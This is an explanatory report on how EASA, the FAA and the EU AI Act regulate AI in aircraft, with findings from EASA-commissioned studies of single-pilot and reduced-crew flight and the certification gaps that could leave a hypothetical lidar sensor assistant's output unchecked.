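The European regulator, EASA, is writing rules specifically for AI. It sorts systems into four levels, described in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). These levels are coarser than the academic scales of automation. The last column shows how they apply to the sensor assistant.

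| Level | What the AI does | Who has authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | People | Logs sensor errors for engineers |
| 1: assistance | Helps a person understand a situation or decide | The person | Recommends Lidar, and the pilot makes the change |
| 2: teaming | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The AI for its own tasks, with a person overseeing it | Changes to Lidar after five seconds of silence |
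| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Mostly or entirely the AI | Chooses sensors on an aircraft that nobody is watching |

The same assistant can fall under two levels. It fits Level 1 if it only recommends a sensor, but if it can change sensors when the pilot doesn't answer, it is deciding automatically, which is Level 2. A manufacturer could not reasonably claim Level 1 just because pilots usually answer.

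EASA's Level 2 covers two ways of sharing tasks, cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI follows a division of tasks that the designers fixed in advance. In collaboration, the person and the AI pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go, which makes it harder to say in advance who checks what.

EASA wants applicants to define a workable role for human oversight, including training, responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover from its errors. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Asking this would have exposed the weakness in the MCAS tests. EASA's 2024 guidance on Level 2 adds that if procedures require a person to validate an AI decision, the system should be able to request a cross-check from that person.

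### Proposals that are not yet rules

None of this AI framework is binding yet. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened it for three months of comments, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). It contains detailed specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 AI, covering assurance of the software and its data, human factors and ethics. A second proposal would build these general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that it was due in 2026. EASA's plan for the work includes amending the rules on air taxis, pilot licensing and air traffic control. EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work includes the first proposal but not the second.

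Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which offers guidance in preparation for rules. It covers operations in which the human may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (which includes systems built from explicit rules), both of which the sensor assistant uses. Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still listed the paper as a proposal.

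The EU's AI Act affects aircraft indirectly. Its Article 108 amended the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on safety-related AI must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA wrote the first proposal in response to those requirements. One of them, Article 14, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it.

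In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US FAA prefers to work within existing aviation rules and introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it. EASA's term "human-AI teaming" fits poorly with that advice, although both regulators want a person to remain accountable.

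The FAA also distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. A sensor assistant with fixed warning thresholds would be much easier to approve than one that adjusts them to each pilot, because the FAA could examine the same version that will fly.

### Flying with one pilot awake

A study of smaller crews is the clearest test of whether automation can replace a crew member's checks. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed two arrangements to EASA. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly part of the cruise alone while the other slept. In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly alone from take-off to landing. EASA commissioned researchers to find out whether either could be as safe as flying with two pilots.

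*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares having one and two pilots on duty in 25 cruise scenarios, ranging from a routine radio call to a fire. The evidence came from published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The simulated rest periods lasted 150 minutes, including time for the sleeping pilot to wake up and be briefed.

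The table shows some of the risks they identified.

| Situation | What a second pilot provides | What happens with one pilot on duty |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot becomes incapacitated | Notices in about 90 seconds on average, in an older simulation | No available device detects every kind of incapacitation as well as a colleague |
| A problem needs both pilots | Helps immediately | The sleeper may be groggy for up to 35 minutes |
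| The cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet | Puts on a mask and helps | The sleeper may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on a mask |
| The pilot needs the toilet | Takes over | Healthy pilots go about every two hours, less than the length of the rest period |

Having the cabin crew check on the pilot every 15 minutes would only partly solve the first problem. If a pilot were equally likely to collapse at any moment between visits, the crew would take seven and a half minutes on average to find out, five times as long as a colleague takes to notice. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

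Cross-checking was one of the hardest functions to replace. In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency made an error in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. One error in a small experiment doesn't establish how often such errors happen, but it shows what a second pilot can contribute. Rutten and colleagues think software could cross-check some predictable tasks, but not every decision. Pilots would have to check the remaining decisions themselves, and a pilot who has misunderstood a situation is likely to misunderstand it again when checking.

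A false position is a particularly difficult case. The paper gives GPS spoofing, in which someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals, as an example of a fault that may trigger no alert. Detecting it depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

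Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a rest period had just been cut short, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test how crews handle a fire that wakes them. Pilots who ended the rest period early, when a passenger first fell ill, had less work than those who waited.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that cruising with one pilot is as safe as cruising with two. They did not show that it is unsafe. Manufacturers had not shared details of their planned systems with the researchers, who therefore could not take any safety benefits of those systems into account. For this reason, EASA limited the finding to current cockpits. It now wants manufacturers to prove the new technology on flights with two pilots before anyone considers removing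 one.

Flying the whole trip with only one pilot aboard would be harder still, because there would be nobody to wake. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, examined this mainly through earlier research and the record of small aircraft, which often fly with one pilot. In US accident data for the 1980s, scheduled airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Those aircraft had nothing like Autoland, so the comparison shows that a backup is valuable, but not that it has to be human.

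An airliner with one pilot would need to be able to fly and land by itself in case that pilot collapsed. The researchers point out that the pilot would then mostly monitor, with occasional and unpredictable decisions to make. This requirement would therefore leave the pilot with a passive job, which people do badly.

Pilots' unions opposed single-pilot operations well before the study, and the US Air Line Pilots Association published a white paper on their dangers in 2019. Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, record that European and international pilots' federations joined the study's consultation group, as did Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. They also describe rising criticism, and the final event was changed from a public one to a restricted meeting of 28 people. The manufacturers argue that advanced cockpits can make up for the absent pilot. Airbus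 told the researchers in 2022 that its design aims included managing drowsiness, reducing workload and limiting the risk of error. Outsiders cannot test the argument without details of how the systems would do this.

### Does every critical condition need a checker?

The study lists cross-checking among the functions that a smaller crew would lose, but the main airworthiness rules do not require a manufacturer to list every critical condition and name who checks it, although several come close. Under 25.1523, for example, a manufacturer must show that the minimum crew can handle its workload, including navigation, collision avoidance, and operating and monitoring the aircraft's systems. The rule therefore makes monitoring part of the crew's official work but does not divide it into individual checks, such as testing a replacement sensor.

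The rules on hidden failures also provide a partial answer. Since the FAA revised 25.1309 in 2024, manufacturers have had to eliminate, as far as practical, failures that stay unnoticed and could combine with another failure to cause a disaster. Where elimination isn't practical, they must minimise how long such failures stay hidden. A lidar that breaks without warning could fall under this requirement, which might lead the manufacturer to add an automatic test. But a working lidar can still match its measurements to the wrong city block, and analysts looking for broken equipment could miss that error.

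The table shows how a manufacturer might satisfy the wording of each requirement and still leave the Lidar unchecked.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer shows | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1302 | The pilot can understand the assistant and intervene | Any instruction to check the replacement |
| 25.1309 | Failures are rare enough, given the expected crew response | Evidence that pilots make the check the analysts expect |
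| 25.1523 | One pilot can handle the workload | The Lidar check, if nobody included it in the workload |
| Article 14, through future aviation rules | The pilot can override the assistant | A reason for the pilot to suspect the Lidar |

EASA has adopted a related principle for AI tools used by approved aviation organisations. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need it if people rely on the output without that verification. The principle would suit a cockpit assistant too, because the manufacturer would have to find out whether anyone checks the assistant's output.

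A sensible rule would let the manufacturer show either that a dangerous condition is rare enough without a check in flight, or that a named person or system will detect it in time. Requiring an in-flight check for every such condition would go too far. Nobody monitors a wing spar in flight, for example, because engineers have made it strong enough and mechanics inspect it on the ground.

Much of the paperwork needed to record this division of responsibilities already exists. A safety assessment under ARP4761A could list "Lidar gives a false position without warning" as a failure of the sensor assistant, with "pilot compares the position with a landmark" as the expected response. A reviewer could then check whether the pilot's procedures include that comparison, and how many pilots made it in the simulator when the false position appeared along with all the assistant's other alerts.
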